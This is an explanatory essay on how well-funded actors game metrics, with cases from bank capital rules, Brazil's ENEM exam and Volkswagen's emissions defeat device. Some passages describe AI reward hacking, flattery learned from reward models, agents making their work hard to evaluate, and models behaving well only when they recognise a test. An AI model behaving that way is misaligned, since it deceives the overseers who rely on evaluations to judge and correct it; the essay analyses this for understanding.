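# How well-resourced actors game governance metrics, and what mechanism design can and cannot do about it

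## Goals, metrics and adversaries with money

A governance metric is a number or grade that regulators, funders or voters use to judge conduct they can't easily observe. Examples include a hospital's waiting times, a school's test results and a factory's reported emissions. Because decisions depend on the metric, those affected have a reason to improve it, which is sometimes easier than improving their conduct. Economists and other social scientists have written about this problem since at least the 1970s.

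In a hypothetical licensing scheme, a regulator wants chemical plants that rarely hurt anyone. It cannot directly observe how safe a plant is, so it computes a safety score from accident records, staff training, written procedures and an inspection visit, and licenses any firm that scores at least 70. The *goal* is safe plants, and the *metric* is the score. The regulator is the *designer*, meaning whoever sets the metric and the consequences attached to it, and a firm that applies is an *agent*. *Gaming* means raising the score, legally or not, in a way that does not make the plant safer. A firm that gains ten points by repairing its valves is not gaming the score, but one that gains them by paying a consultant to rewrite its procedures manual is, if nobody in the plant works differently afterwards. The *stakes* are how much the firm's payoff changes when the score changes. Here they are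 concentrated at the threshold, because a firm gains the licence by moving from 69 to 70 and gains nothing by moving from 80 to 81.

### Three statements of the problem

The best-known statement of this problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries began targeting quantities that had kept a stable relationship with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down (Thomas and Uminsky, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, 2020). Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) kept that wording in an article on the European Central Bank. McIntyre (2000) reports the usual explanation, that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If the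 authorities restrain one type, business moves to another that the target leaves out.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier. He presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, and it was published as Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. The paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), proposes two "pessimistic laws": the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence was, by his own account, predominantly anecdotal. In one example, people in Chicago trusted the city's census more than its vote counts, even though the vote counts had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money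 and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

The version most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), which is about audit in British universities, and it follows an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin.

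Goodhart's sentence is about a correlation. Applied to the licensing scheme, it implies that the old link between scores and accidents will weaken once licences depend on scores. Campbell adds a second harm, to the plant itself, because engineers may spend time on paperwork that they used to spend on maintenance. He also says that both harms grow as more depends on the metric. Strathern's wording is the broadest and, read literally, too strong, since a score that firms have learned to game can still separate the worst plants from the best. Campbell's version is probably the most useful to a designer, who can change how much depends on the metric.

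### Four ways a metric fails

None of these sentences describes how the link breaks, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways. In its set-up, which is a general form of the licensing scheme, a regulator cares about a goal G, sees only a metric M, and permits whatever has M at or above a threshold c. In the licensing scheme, c is 70.

*Regressional* failure can arise from noise alone. If a score equals true safety plus a random error, a regulator who selects for high scores also selects for positive errors. Suppose true safety follows a bell curve across firms, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the error follows a bell curve around zero with the same spread. A firm that scores 70 then has an expected true safety of 65, and one that scores 90 has 75. High scorers are safer on average, but their scores overstate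 their safety, and the gap widens as the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

*Extremal* failure occurs when scores move outside the range in which anyone has checked the metric. Suppose the regulator calibrated its formula on plants with between ten and fifty written procedures, where more procedures went with fewer accidents. A plant with four thousand procedures would score very well even though its operators had read none of them.

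*Causal* failure results from the regulator's own intervention. Careful firms tend to employ a full-time safety officer, so the formula gives points for having one. The regulator then pays for an officer at every plant, and scores rise everywhere, but the carelessness that caused the accidents remains. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University gives a neater example, in which policy-makers try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings.

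*Adversarial* failure involves an agent with its own aims. Noise, extrapolation and clumsy intervention would cause problems for the regulator even if no firm cared about its score. An adversary can deliberately make any of them worse, so Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two types.

In the case called adversarial misalignment, an agent that already has its own goal exploits a metric it did not choose. A regulator's score can be written as G + X, where G reflects safety and X is everything else in the score. Suppose a company with forty plants wants to run a profitable but hazardous process at some of them. It knows that tidy paperwork earns points, so it puts the process in the plants with the tidiest paperwork, where those points help offset any lost to the hazard. The company has falsified nothing, but a regulator who licenses every plant scoring above 70 will approve the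 hazardous process more often than if the company had placed it at random.

In the other case, the regulator creates the motive by rewarding high scores on the metric. The agent then looks for a cause of high scores that the regulator ignored. For example, a firm might notice that the accident record covers only its own employees and give the dangerous jobs to contractors. The regulator had left contractors out of the formula because, before licensing, firms hardly differed in how they used them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "cobra effect".

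The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001, from a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the bounty. This probably never happened. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story to an 1873 newspaper item, printed after the Madras government had paid £15,728 in a year for more than 1.25 million snakes and then cut the bounty. The item reported an allegation of breeding but cast doubt on it in the same sentence. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no instance. Naturalists it consulted in 1887 thought breeding for the reward "highly improbable". The society, a conservation group that would like the story retired, found no prosecution and no contemporary record of a breeding operation,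 though this doesn't prove that nobody bred snakes.

A rat bounty in colonial Hanoi is better documented. The historian Michael Vann pieced the episode together from French colonial archives and described it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In April 1902, officials who feared plague offered a few cents for every rat tail brought to a police station. Reported kills soon passed 7,000 on many days and 20,000 at the peak. After about three months, the officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed, and that smugglers were bringing in more from the surrounding region.

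Industrial firms have produced a modern equivalent. Under a Kyoto Protocol scheme, plants in Russia earned tradable credits for destroying two very potent greenhouse waste gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* explains that the credits could be worth more than the destruction cost, so plants could profit by making extra waste gas and destroying it. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste generation at the plants rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Their case rests on timing and the price of credits, without an admission from anyone at the plants, but an innocent explanation would have to account for why the rise began when extra waste started to earn money.

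### Lawful gaming and fraud

Officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail, so someone who delivered a tail and let the rat go had met their terms exactly, and it is not obvious that this was a crime. Other cases were clearly crimes. Thomas and Uminsky describe teachers and principals in several American states who altered their pupils' test answers, and employees of the bank Wells Fargo who, under pressure to sell each customer more products, opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

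Much of the interesting behaviour falls between the two. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which a school system paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell notes that people still disagreed about a milder practice, drilling pupils on similar items from other tests. In the invented scheme, forging an accident log is fraud, but moving dangerous jobs to a contractor is legal unless a rule forbids it.

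Both belong to the same subject because both leave the designer with a score that no longer reflects safety, and because an agent can choose whichever is cheaper. A fine can deter forgery, but it does nothing about the contractors, since no one has broken a rule, so there the regulator has to change the metric. Defining gaming as fraud alone would also leave out the methods wealthy firms are best equipped to use, because finding a lawful way to reach 70 takes lawyers and specialists.

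### What money buys

A *well-resourced adversary* has four advantages over an ordinary applicant.

A well-resourced firm can raise its score more cheaply. Suppose two firms start at 60, and each would have to spend $400,000 to gain a point through real safety improvements. The small firm would have to hire outside consultants to game the metric, at $500,000 a point, so it does better by improving safety. The large firm has a compliance department that has studied the formula across forty plants and can game a point for $50,000. It reaches 70 for $500,000, where real safety would have cost $4 million. Economists would say that the two firms differ in *gaming ability*. Sometimes an agent can buy this ability. Thomas and Uminsky point to marketplaces for fake reviews and fake followers. A rich firm may also pay less for real safety, so the incentive to game depends on the price of a gamed point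 relative to a real one, not on wealth alone.

Then there is tolerance of risk. An owner with a single plant may refuse a gamble that pays on average, since losing would end the business. A company with forty plants can take the gamble forty times and collect something close to the average. (A firm on the edge of bankruptcy may be just as bold, for the opposite reason.)

Well-funded companies can also pay for repeated assessments. With the random error from the earlier example, a plant whose true safety is 60 has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring 70 or more on one assessment. If the regulator allows ten independent attempts and counts the best, the chance rises to about 82 per cent, even though the plant is no safer. Where the rules allow one attempt per applicant, a company that can afford to set up ten legal entities may still get ten attempts.

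Influencing the measurer differs from other kinds of gaming because it changes the metric rather than the plant. A firm can recruit former inspectors, sponsor the research behind the formula, or sit on the committee that decides how much an accident counts. If the committee halves that weight, a dangerous plant may pass without the firm gaming any of the remaining items.

### Choosing rules for self-interested agents

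Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what rules a designer should set when the people subject to them know more than the designer and have their own interests. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory because it starts from a desired outcome, and the aim is to find out whether any institution would produce it. In his example, an energy authority should choose oil in one state of the world and gas in another, but only two consumers, Alice and Bob, know which state holds. If the authority asks them, Alice always names the state that yields gas and Bob the state that yields oil, so the authority ends up tossing a coin. Maskin then has Alice choose a row and Bob a column in a table whose four cells are oil, coal, nuclear power and gas. He arranges the cells so that their selfish choices lead to oil when oil is right and gas when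 gas is right, without the authority needing to know the state.

A *mechanism* is the full set of such rules, which turn reports, measurements and audits into rewards and penalties. It is *incentive-compatible* if agents do best by reporting truthfully or complying. In the strict version, telling the truth must be an agent's best choice whatever the others do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) credits this version to Leonid Hurwicz. A weaker version requires only that telling the truth be best on average, given what the agent expects the others to do. Designers often add a participation constraint, which requires that nobody end up worse off for taking part. Under an incentive-compatible mechanism, agents tell the truth because lying would leave them worse off, whatever their character. The theory also identifies goals that no mechanism can achieve.

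In the licensing scheme, an unsafe firm can admit that it is unsafe and get nothing, or pretend to be safe and gain a licence worth V. With probability p, the regulator finds out, withdraws the licence and imposes a fine F. Pretending therefore brings (1 − p)V − pF on average, so a firm that cares only about its average payoff will be honest when p is at least V/(V + F). If the licence is worth $3 million and the fine is $9 million, the regulator must catch at least one pretender in four. If one firm has lawyers and consultants who can cut its chance of detection to one in ten, the fine needed to keep it honest rises to $27 million, while $9 million is still enough for the other firms.

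## How a score loses meaning when some can afford to raise it

That calculation assumes that the regulator sometimes discovers whether a plant is safe. Often it has only the score. Economists have modeled both harms that Campbell and Goodhart described: the neglect of whatever a score leaves out and the weakening of the score's link with real quality.

### Effort moves to what counts

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of why agents neglect unmeasured tasks. An agent has several tasks, the designer can measure only some of them, and rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. They worried that teachers whose pay depends on test results would concentrate on "the narrowly defined basic skills that are tested on standardized exams", a passage quoted by Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) in *Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian exams. Baker (1992)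 showed that incentive pay distorts effort whenever the performance measure is imperfectly correlated with the true objective.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) restates the model for AI systems in a form simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a safety engineer has ten hours a week to divide between inspecting valves and talking to operators about near misses. The two tasks matter equally to safety. The output of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The licensing score counts only the valve inspections.

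An engineer who cares only about safety spends five hours on each task, which yields √5, or 2.24, per task and 4.47 in total. Wang and Huang use λ for the share of the agent's motive that comes from the score; the remaining 1 − λ comes from the designer's goal. Suppose λ is one half and the engineer values a unit of score as much as a unit of safety. Valve inspection then has a weight of 1 (half from the score and half from the goal), while the conversations have a weight of only 0.5, all from the goal. The engineer maximises √h₁ + 0.5√h₂, where h₁ is the hours spent on inspection and h₂ the hours spent on conversations. At the best split, an extra minute adds the same value in either task, so 1/(2√h₁) = 0.5/(2√h₂). That makes √h₁ twice √h₂, and h₁ four times h₂, so the engineer inspects valves for eight hours and talks to operators for two.

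Measured output rises 26 per cent, from 2.24 to 2.83, but output from the conversations falls 37 per cent. The total drops 5 per cent, from 4.47 to 4.24, so the plant becomes slightly less safe even though its recorded performance improves markedly.

The loss depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.1, the engineer moves about half an hour from one task to the other, which reduces the value by roughly 0.1 per cent. When λ is 0.9, the loss is 23 per cent. An engineer who cares only about the score gives up the conversations altogether, and the loss rises to 29 per cent.

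Money has little effect on this. A plant with twenty engineer-hours splits them sixteen and four, in the same proportions, and does more of both jobs. If λ were the same everywhere, the regulator could still rank plants by score. The ranking fails when motives differ, because an engineer who cares only about safety scores 2.24 and ranks below a colleague who scores 2.83 at a less safe plant.

Wang and Huang apply the model to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its training score without doing what its developers want. Developers often train a system with a reward model, a second program that grades its answers. Because any grading covers fewer qualities than people care about, Wang and Huang conclude that the system will neglect some qualities whichever training method the developer chooses. They see one advantage over human cases, since a developer can look inside the reward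 model and measure how strongly it responds to each quality. If human raters struggle to tell pleasing answers from correct ones, the reward model will put too much weight on pleasing people, and the system will learn to flatter.

They turn this into a *distortion index*, which divides the agent's effective weight on a quality by the weight it deserves. In the example the index is 1 for valves and 0.5 for conversations. When hours are limited, the index is useful only for comparing tasks, so Wang and Huang are wrong to treat 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little. Valve inspection has an index of exactly 1 but gets eight hours instead of five. If its reward is cut by a fifth, the index drops to 0.9, yet inspection still gets 7.6 hours.

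The paper's other main result concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create 55 qualities to check and a hundred create 5,050. A developer who adds five checks per tool covers 91 per cent of these qualities with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

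They also say that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but this does not follow from falling coverage alone. Suppose the square-root example has a hundred equally valuable tasks, only one of them is scored, and the weights stay at 1 and 0.5. The agent gives the scored task about 4 per cent of its time instead of 1 per cent, and the loss is only half a per cent. If the developer instead puts a hundred tasks' worth of reward on that one task, the agent gives it 99 per cent of its time and the loss is 80 per cent. Low coverage is dangerous mainly when the developer also strongly rewards the little it can check.

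Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent will spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. A more capable agent could then leave its developer worse off.

### One number for two traits

Gaming can also make a score less informative without changing anyone's real conduct. Suppose the regulator drops the pass mark and instead reduces each plant's annual fee in proportion to its estimated safety. It wants the reduction to match true safety as closely as possible. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) analyses this kind of problem.

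In their model every agent has two traits. The trait η (eta) is true quality, which equals the score the agent would get if nothing depended on it, and γ (gamma) is gaming ability. The designer sees a score x and grants a benefit y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the score and β₀ is a constant. Raising the score by b points costs the agent b²/(2mγ), where m captures how easy the score is for everyone to manipulate. Each point brings in β. The agent adds points until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens when b/(mγ) = β, or b = mβγ. So the designer sees

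x = η + mβγ.

Gaming rises with the agent's ability and with the weight the designer puts on the score. It does harm only when γ differs between agents. If γ were the same for everyone, every score would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. Suppose m is 1 and β is 0.59. A plant one unit safer than average, with average gaming ability, then gets the same score as a plant of average safety whose owner is 1.7 units better than average at gaming, so the regulator cannot tell them apart. If β were 1, the owner would need an advantage of only one unit.

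The designer's error is the benefit minus true quality, which works out as

y − η = −(1 − β)η + mβ²γ + β₀.

Choose β₀ so that the errors average to zero, and suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated. The average squared error, or loss, is then

L = (1 − β)²Var(η) + m²β⁴Var(γ),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a trait varies. The part with (1 − β)² is the cost of ignoring real differences in safety, and it shrinks as β rises towards 1. The part with β⁴ is the cost of rewarding gaming. It grows very fast, because a higher β makes firms game more and also pays them more for each gamed point.

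The table sets m and Var(η) to 1 and compares four policies.

| Policy | β if Var(γ) = 1 | Loss | β if Var(γ) = 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Give it full weight | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

This example uses the columns for Var(γ) = 1. A designer who studied the scores before anything depended on them would see x = η and give them full weight. Firms would respond by gaming, and the loss would be 1, no better than if the designer ignored the score and gave every plant the same reduction. Suppose the designer then re-estimates the weight from the new data. The best weight for data that firms produced under a weight of β is 1/(1 + β²), so the designer drops the weight from 1 to 0.5. Firms then game less, so the next estimate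 rises to 0.8. The next two estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles near 0.68.

The designer does better by committing to a weight of 0.59 than by using 0.68, the weight that fits the data exactly. Frankel and Kartik explain this by dividing the designer's loss into two parts, one from information the score doesn't provide and one from the designer underusing the score. At 0.68 the loss from missing information is 0.318 and the loss from underuse is zero. At 0.59 firms game less, so the first loss falls to 0.258 while the second rises to 0.031, for a total of 0.289. A small reduction from 0.68 always helps, because the loss from underuse barely rises at first while the information improves immediately.

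The promise is hard to keep. Once firms have adjusted to 0.59, the data support a weight of 0.74, and a new head of the agency could present an increase as better use of the evidence. The increase would work until firms adjusted to it. Competing lenders cannot make such a promise, since a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would be at a disadvantage to banks that used them fully. Frankel and Kartik see a possible case for government intervention there.

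Keeping the promise removes only about 9 per cent of the loss in this example. The rest remains because one number cannot separate two traits. Any positive weight makes gaming worthwhile, and a weight of zero discards all the score's information about safety.

The remaining loss grows as firms become more unequal in gaming ability. If only a few large firms hire specialists and Var(γ) quadruples, the best achievable loss rises to 0.46, and giving the score full weight becomes four times as bad as ignoring it. Doubling m does the same harm, because the loss depends on m²Var(γ), and m can double without any decision by the regulator. If insurers start using the regulator's grade to set premiums, so that each unit of it is worth twice as much to a firm, firms will game twice as hard at any given β. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) had already described this side effect in a more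 general model, in which showing agents' actions to additional observers can leave existing observers less well informed. Its main result is that when stakes are higher, agents' actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would do if nobody were judging them.

With m and both variances at 1, a correlation of +0.5 between quality and gaming ability halves the best achievable loss, to about 0.145, because the agents who game most tend to deserve high scores anyway. A correlation of −0.5 raises the loss to about 0.43. Frankel and Kartik think a positive correlation is likely among students, since family money helps with both schooling and test preparation. They find a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, because people who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

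The analysis so far assumes that the designer places no value on gaming. But a college might value the ability to study for a test, which is part of γ. Frankel and Kartik show that a designer who cares enough about γ should put more weight on the score than repeated re-estimation would give it, the opposite of what the example suggests. The model also allows only straight-line rules. In 2020 slides on the same work, they note that curved rules typically do better, though straight-line rules are easier to verify and commit to.

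### When cleaning up a metric backfires

A regulator might try to reduce m by removing the parts of the score that are easiest to game. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that doing this only partway can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms. When scores decide who gets one of a fixed number of places, removing those parts always reduces average gaming.

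Suppose the safety score is the sum of true safety, with a variance of 1, and the quality of a plant's paperwork, with a variance of 9. An insurer who knows this gives a discount of 0.10 per point, because only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects safety. A firm that improves its paperwork by one unit therefore earns 0.10. Now the regulator halves the weight of paperwork in the score. Paperwork's contribution to the variance falls to 2.25, so the insurer trusts the score more and raises the discount to 1/3.25, or about 0.31, per point. A unit of paperwork now raises the score by only half a point, but that half point earns 0.15, so gaming the score pays about 50% more than before.

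The regulator would have to cut paperwork to less than a ninth of its original weight before the incentive to game fell below its initial level. If paperwork had initially been the smaller source of variation, any cut would have reduced that incentive.

Suppose instead that the regulator licenses the fifty plants with the highest scores. A firm's gain from an extra point now depends on how many rivals it overtakes, not on how much anyone trusts the score. At paperwork's original weight, a unit of paperwork raises a plant's score by 0.32 standard deviations. Halving the weight reduces that to 0.28, and deeper cuts reduce it further. This calculation leaves out the extra variation in scores that new gaming would create, but Gans and Kominers find the same pattern when they solve for the equilibrium in both kinds of market.

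Competition for ranks also differs in how rewards affect manipulation. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), which studies contests where AI makes routine output easy to produce, finds that shifting prizes towards the top ranks reduces the share of contestants who manipulate the metric and raises average performance. A designer of a contest for ranked prizes therefore cannot simply apply Frankel and Kartik's advice to make rewards less sensitive to the score.

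### German banks and their own risk estimates

Bank capital rules provide a large test of what happens when a regulator makes a requirement more sensitive to a number that firms can influence. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could choose how to calculate the amount it needed. The standard approach required the same proportion of capital for the unsecured part of almost every corporate loan. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and lower estimates reduced the capital required.

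Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to follow those estimates. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models. These were the largest banks and made about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital charges, so the banks moved their portfolios over gradually. For several years, a bank's estimates of default probability set the capital charge for some of its loans but not for others.

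A company may borrow from two of these banks, one of which has moved the loan to the model-based approach while the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the chance that the company will default in the coming year, but only the first can hold less capital by giving a low estimate. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined the capital charge. At the median estimate, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

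The borrowers were no safer than usual. In every year from 2008 to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, the model-based loans defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. The same banks' estimates for their other loans had no such bias. In a much smaller sample of interest rates, the banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than the rules required of them for the unsecured part of these loans.

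Underreporting was greatest at low default probabilities, where the capital charge rises most steeply and a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Banks with little spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. For a regulator, this resembles the bad kind of correlation in Frankel and Kartik's model, because the banks that gained most from gaming were the least able to absorb losses.

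Banks could have moved their most flattering portfolios to models first, which might explain some of the difference. Comparing estimates for the same borrower addresses much of this problem, and the link with incentives also appears among model-based loans alone, where the order of approval cannot explain it. However, banks also had a reason to make their estimates for the comparison group, the loans still waiting for approval, look accurate, because they submitted those estimates to the supervisors who would decide on the models.

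Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates for existing customers when loans moved to the new approach. The bias was larger in new lending, where estimates fell short of actual default rates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. One possible explanation is that banks stopped recording unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers, which a supervisor could miss when approving the model.

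Only large banks could afford the models, and they expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. But among the 45 banks, the larger ones underreported less. Behn and colleagues suggest that the larger banks may have had other ways to reduce their charges.

The estimates were too low, but they still ranked borrowers soundly. The models behind the model-based loans were slightly better than those behind the other loans at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A ranking is enough for a lender choosing between two applicants, but a capital charge depends on how likely default is, so setting it correctly requires accurate estimates.

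Going back to a flat charge, which in Frankel and Kartik's terms sets β to zero, would remove the reason to underreport but ignore real differences in risk. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, put loans into broad groups with one charge for each, and critics complained that banks then favoured the riskier loans in a group, which earned more for the same capital. Basel III later kept the banks' models but limited how far the models could lower the charge, which is close to choosing a smaller β.

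### An exam that improved when more depended on it

Reyes and colleagues studied a case where higher stakes made a score more informative. Brazil's government created a national exam, the ENEM, in 1998 to provide information on high schools' performance, and redesigned it in 2009 for university admissions. The federal universities, which are free and highly selective, then began to replace their own entrance exams with it, some immediately and others five or more years later. Most students attend university in their home state, so for a time the exam mattered far more to students in some states than in others. Reyes and colleagues compared results as the stakes rose, using data on about 2.5 million final-year students at schools where many students took the exam whether or not universities used it.

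The score gap between private and public schools widened by 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9 per cent, because scores rose among private pupils, who were wealthier, and hardly changed among public pupils. The gain was enough to move a private pupil who would previously have just qualified for a middling federal programme into one at the 58th percentile of selectivity in the state. The gap with public schools widened more, by 0.18 standard deviations, for private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation.

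Yet the scores became better predictors of success at university. Their correlation with staying in college and graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. The absolute changes were small; the correlation with completing a degree, for example, rose by 0.033. That correlation also rose among students on the same programme, so a better match between students and courses does not explain the increase. The wage data came too early in students' careers to be conclusive.

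An analysis of individual exam questions suggests why. Private pupils improved on a wide range of skills from school and college curricula, and they tended to improve most on the skills that best predicted university results. Preparing for the exam seems to have taught them things they later needed. Universities want students who can learn new material, so in this case some of the gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model is an ability the designer wants to select for.

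In the model, an agent with nothing at stake also reveals its quality exactly, whereas teenagers may not try very hard on an exam that doesn't count. Reyes and colleagues could not observe effort, though they think private pupils may have tried harder once the exam counted. Before then, private schools were already coaching pupils for the universities' own entrance exams, and they probably switched to coaching for the ENEM. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether an admissions system with less coaching overall would select better students.

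Most earlier research on high-stakes testing is less encouraging. Reyes and colleagues cite studies in which teachers narrowed their lessons, concentrated on particular pupils or cheated. In other studies they cite, gains on the high-stakes test did not always carry over to other tests. Many of those tests were used to hold schools or teachers accountable, and a teacher under pressure can raise a school's average without helping most pupils. An applicant who will have to pass the university course has more reason to learn the material.

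### Working out what to expect

The German and Brazilian results differ largely because of what it took to raise the score. Lowering a default estimate did not make the borrower any less risky, whereas raising an exam score usually took study. For each item in a safety score, a regulator can work out the cheapest way to gain the point and how that would affect the plant. If the cheapest way to score well on an emergency drill is to practise emergencies, large firms' specialist trainers may widen the gap between rich and poor plants and still make the score more accurate. Points for written procedures, which a firm can buy, are more likely to lose their meaning, as the German estimates did.

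Neglect depends instead on whether the unmeasured work competes with the measured work for the same hours. Wang and Huang point out that unmeasured qualities suffer less when effort on a measured one also improves them, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. An emergency drill could therefore make a plant's score a better guide to its readiness while still taking hours away from maintenance.

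The answer also depends on the designer's goal. The ENEM's higher stakes helped a university that wanted the applicants most likely to graduate, but not one that wanted to give poorer applicants a better chance, even though both would have looked at the same scores.

Both studies could check the scores against later outcomes (defaults and degrees). A regulator can do the same if it collects outcome data before and after it raises the stakes attached to a score. That is easier for loans than for chemical plants, where serious accidents are so rare that a score could lose most of its meaning years before the accident record showed it.

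## Behaving well only while being tested

A regulator who cannot wait years for an accident record can test a plant directly, for example by sending an inspector to measure the smoke from its chimney. But if the operator runs the filters only while the inspector is there, even an accurate reading won't show how much the plant pollutes during the rest of the year.

To do this, an operator must be able to recognise the test and switch easily between clean and dirty running, and nobody must be watching its ordinary operation. An operator cannot install filters just for an inspection if the work takes a month, and it gains little by turning filters off if a neighbour keeps a camera on the chimney. Large companies have an advantage because they can design the switch once and use it everywhere.

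### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Suppose an operator recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary operation for a test. It complies whenever it believes it is being tested and breaks the rules otherwise. Its violation rate is then 1 per cent in tests and 95 per cent in ordinary operation.

A regulator who distrusts a small sample might run 10,000 tests instead of 100. About 1% of the tests will show a violation in either case, but the margin of error will shrink from roughly two percentage points to 0.2. The regulator will then be much more confident in a figure that is still 94 points too low.

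An operator that complies only when it suspects a test may recognise a share r of tests and mistake a share f of ordinary operation for a test. Its violation rate is then 1 − r in tests and 1 − f in ordinary operation, a gap of r − f. The number of tests does not appear in this expression. The gap closes only when r equals f. A test that looks exactly like ordinary use guarantees this, because the operator has the same evidence in both situations. An operator that suspects a test 5 per cent of the time will fail 95 per cent of such tests. It can pass them reliably only by complying nearly all the time, which is what the regulator wanted.

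With the same numbers, a pass is evidence of honesty only if operators cannot recognise the test. Suppose half of all operators are honest, and an honest one fails 1 per cent of tests through bad luck. Honest and dishonest operators both pass the recognisable test 99 per cent of the time, so the probability that an operator who passes is honest stays at 50 per cent. If the test is indistinguishable from ordinary use, a dishonest operator passes only 5 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the probability of honesty to 95 per cent. In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI models also learn to "perform for the test", and where a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave once people rely on it.

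A single failure would not prove cheating. If the cheating operator's lapses are independent, a hundred tests will expose it 63 per cent of the time, but in this example an honest operator would fail at least one of a hundred tests equally often. The lapses may not be independent either. Software that recognises a particular test will probably recognise it every time, in which case repeating the test exposes nothing.

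### Volkswagen's diesel engines

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include results from a standard emissions test. During the test, the car runs in place on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American test cycle imitates an 11-mile city trip and lasts about 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators publish the exact conditions so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

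In a January 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen accepted a detailed account of how it used that description. In 2006, while its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, their supervisors realised that the company could not build one that would both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and attract enough buyers. The engineers wrote software that checked whether the car was following one of the published test cycles. If it was, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise, the software cut back the emissions controls. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those at a meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

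The switch was easy to add because a computer already controlled the engine, whereas running clean all the time would have had practical drawbacks. Volkswagen's larger diesels cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using enough of it on the road would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing. In the smaller engines, cleaner running put more strain on the exhaust system.

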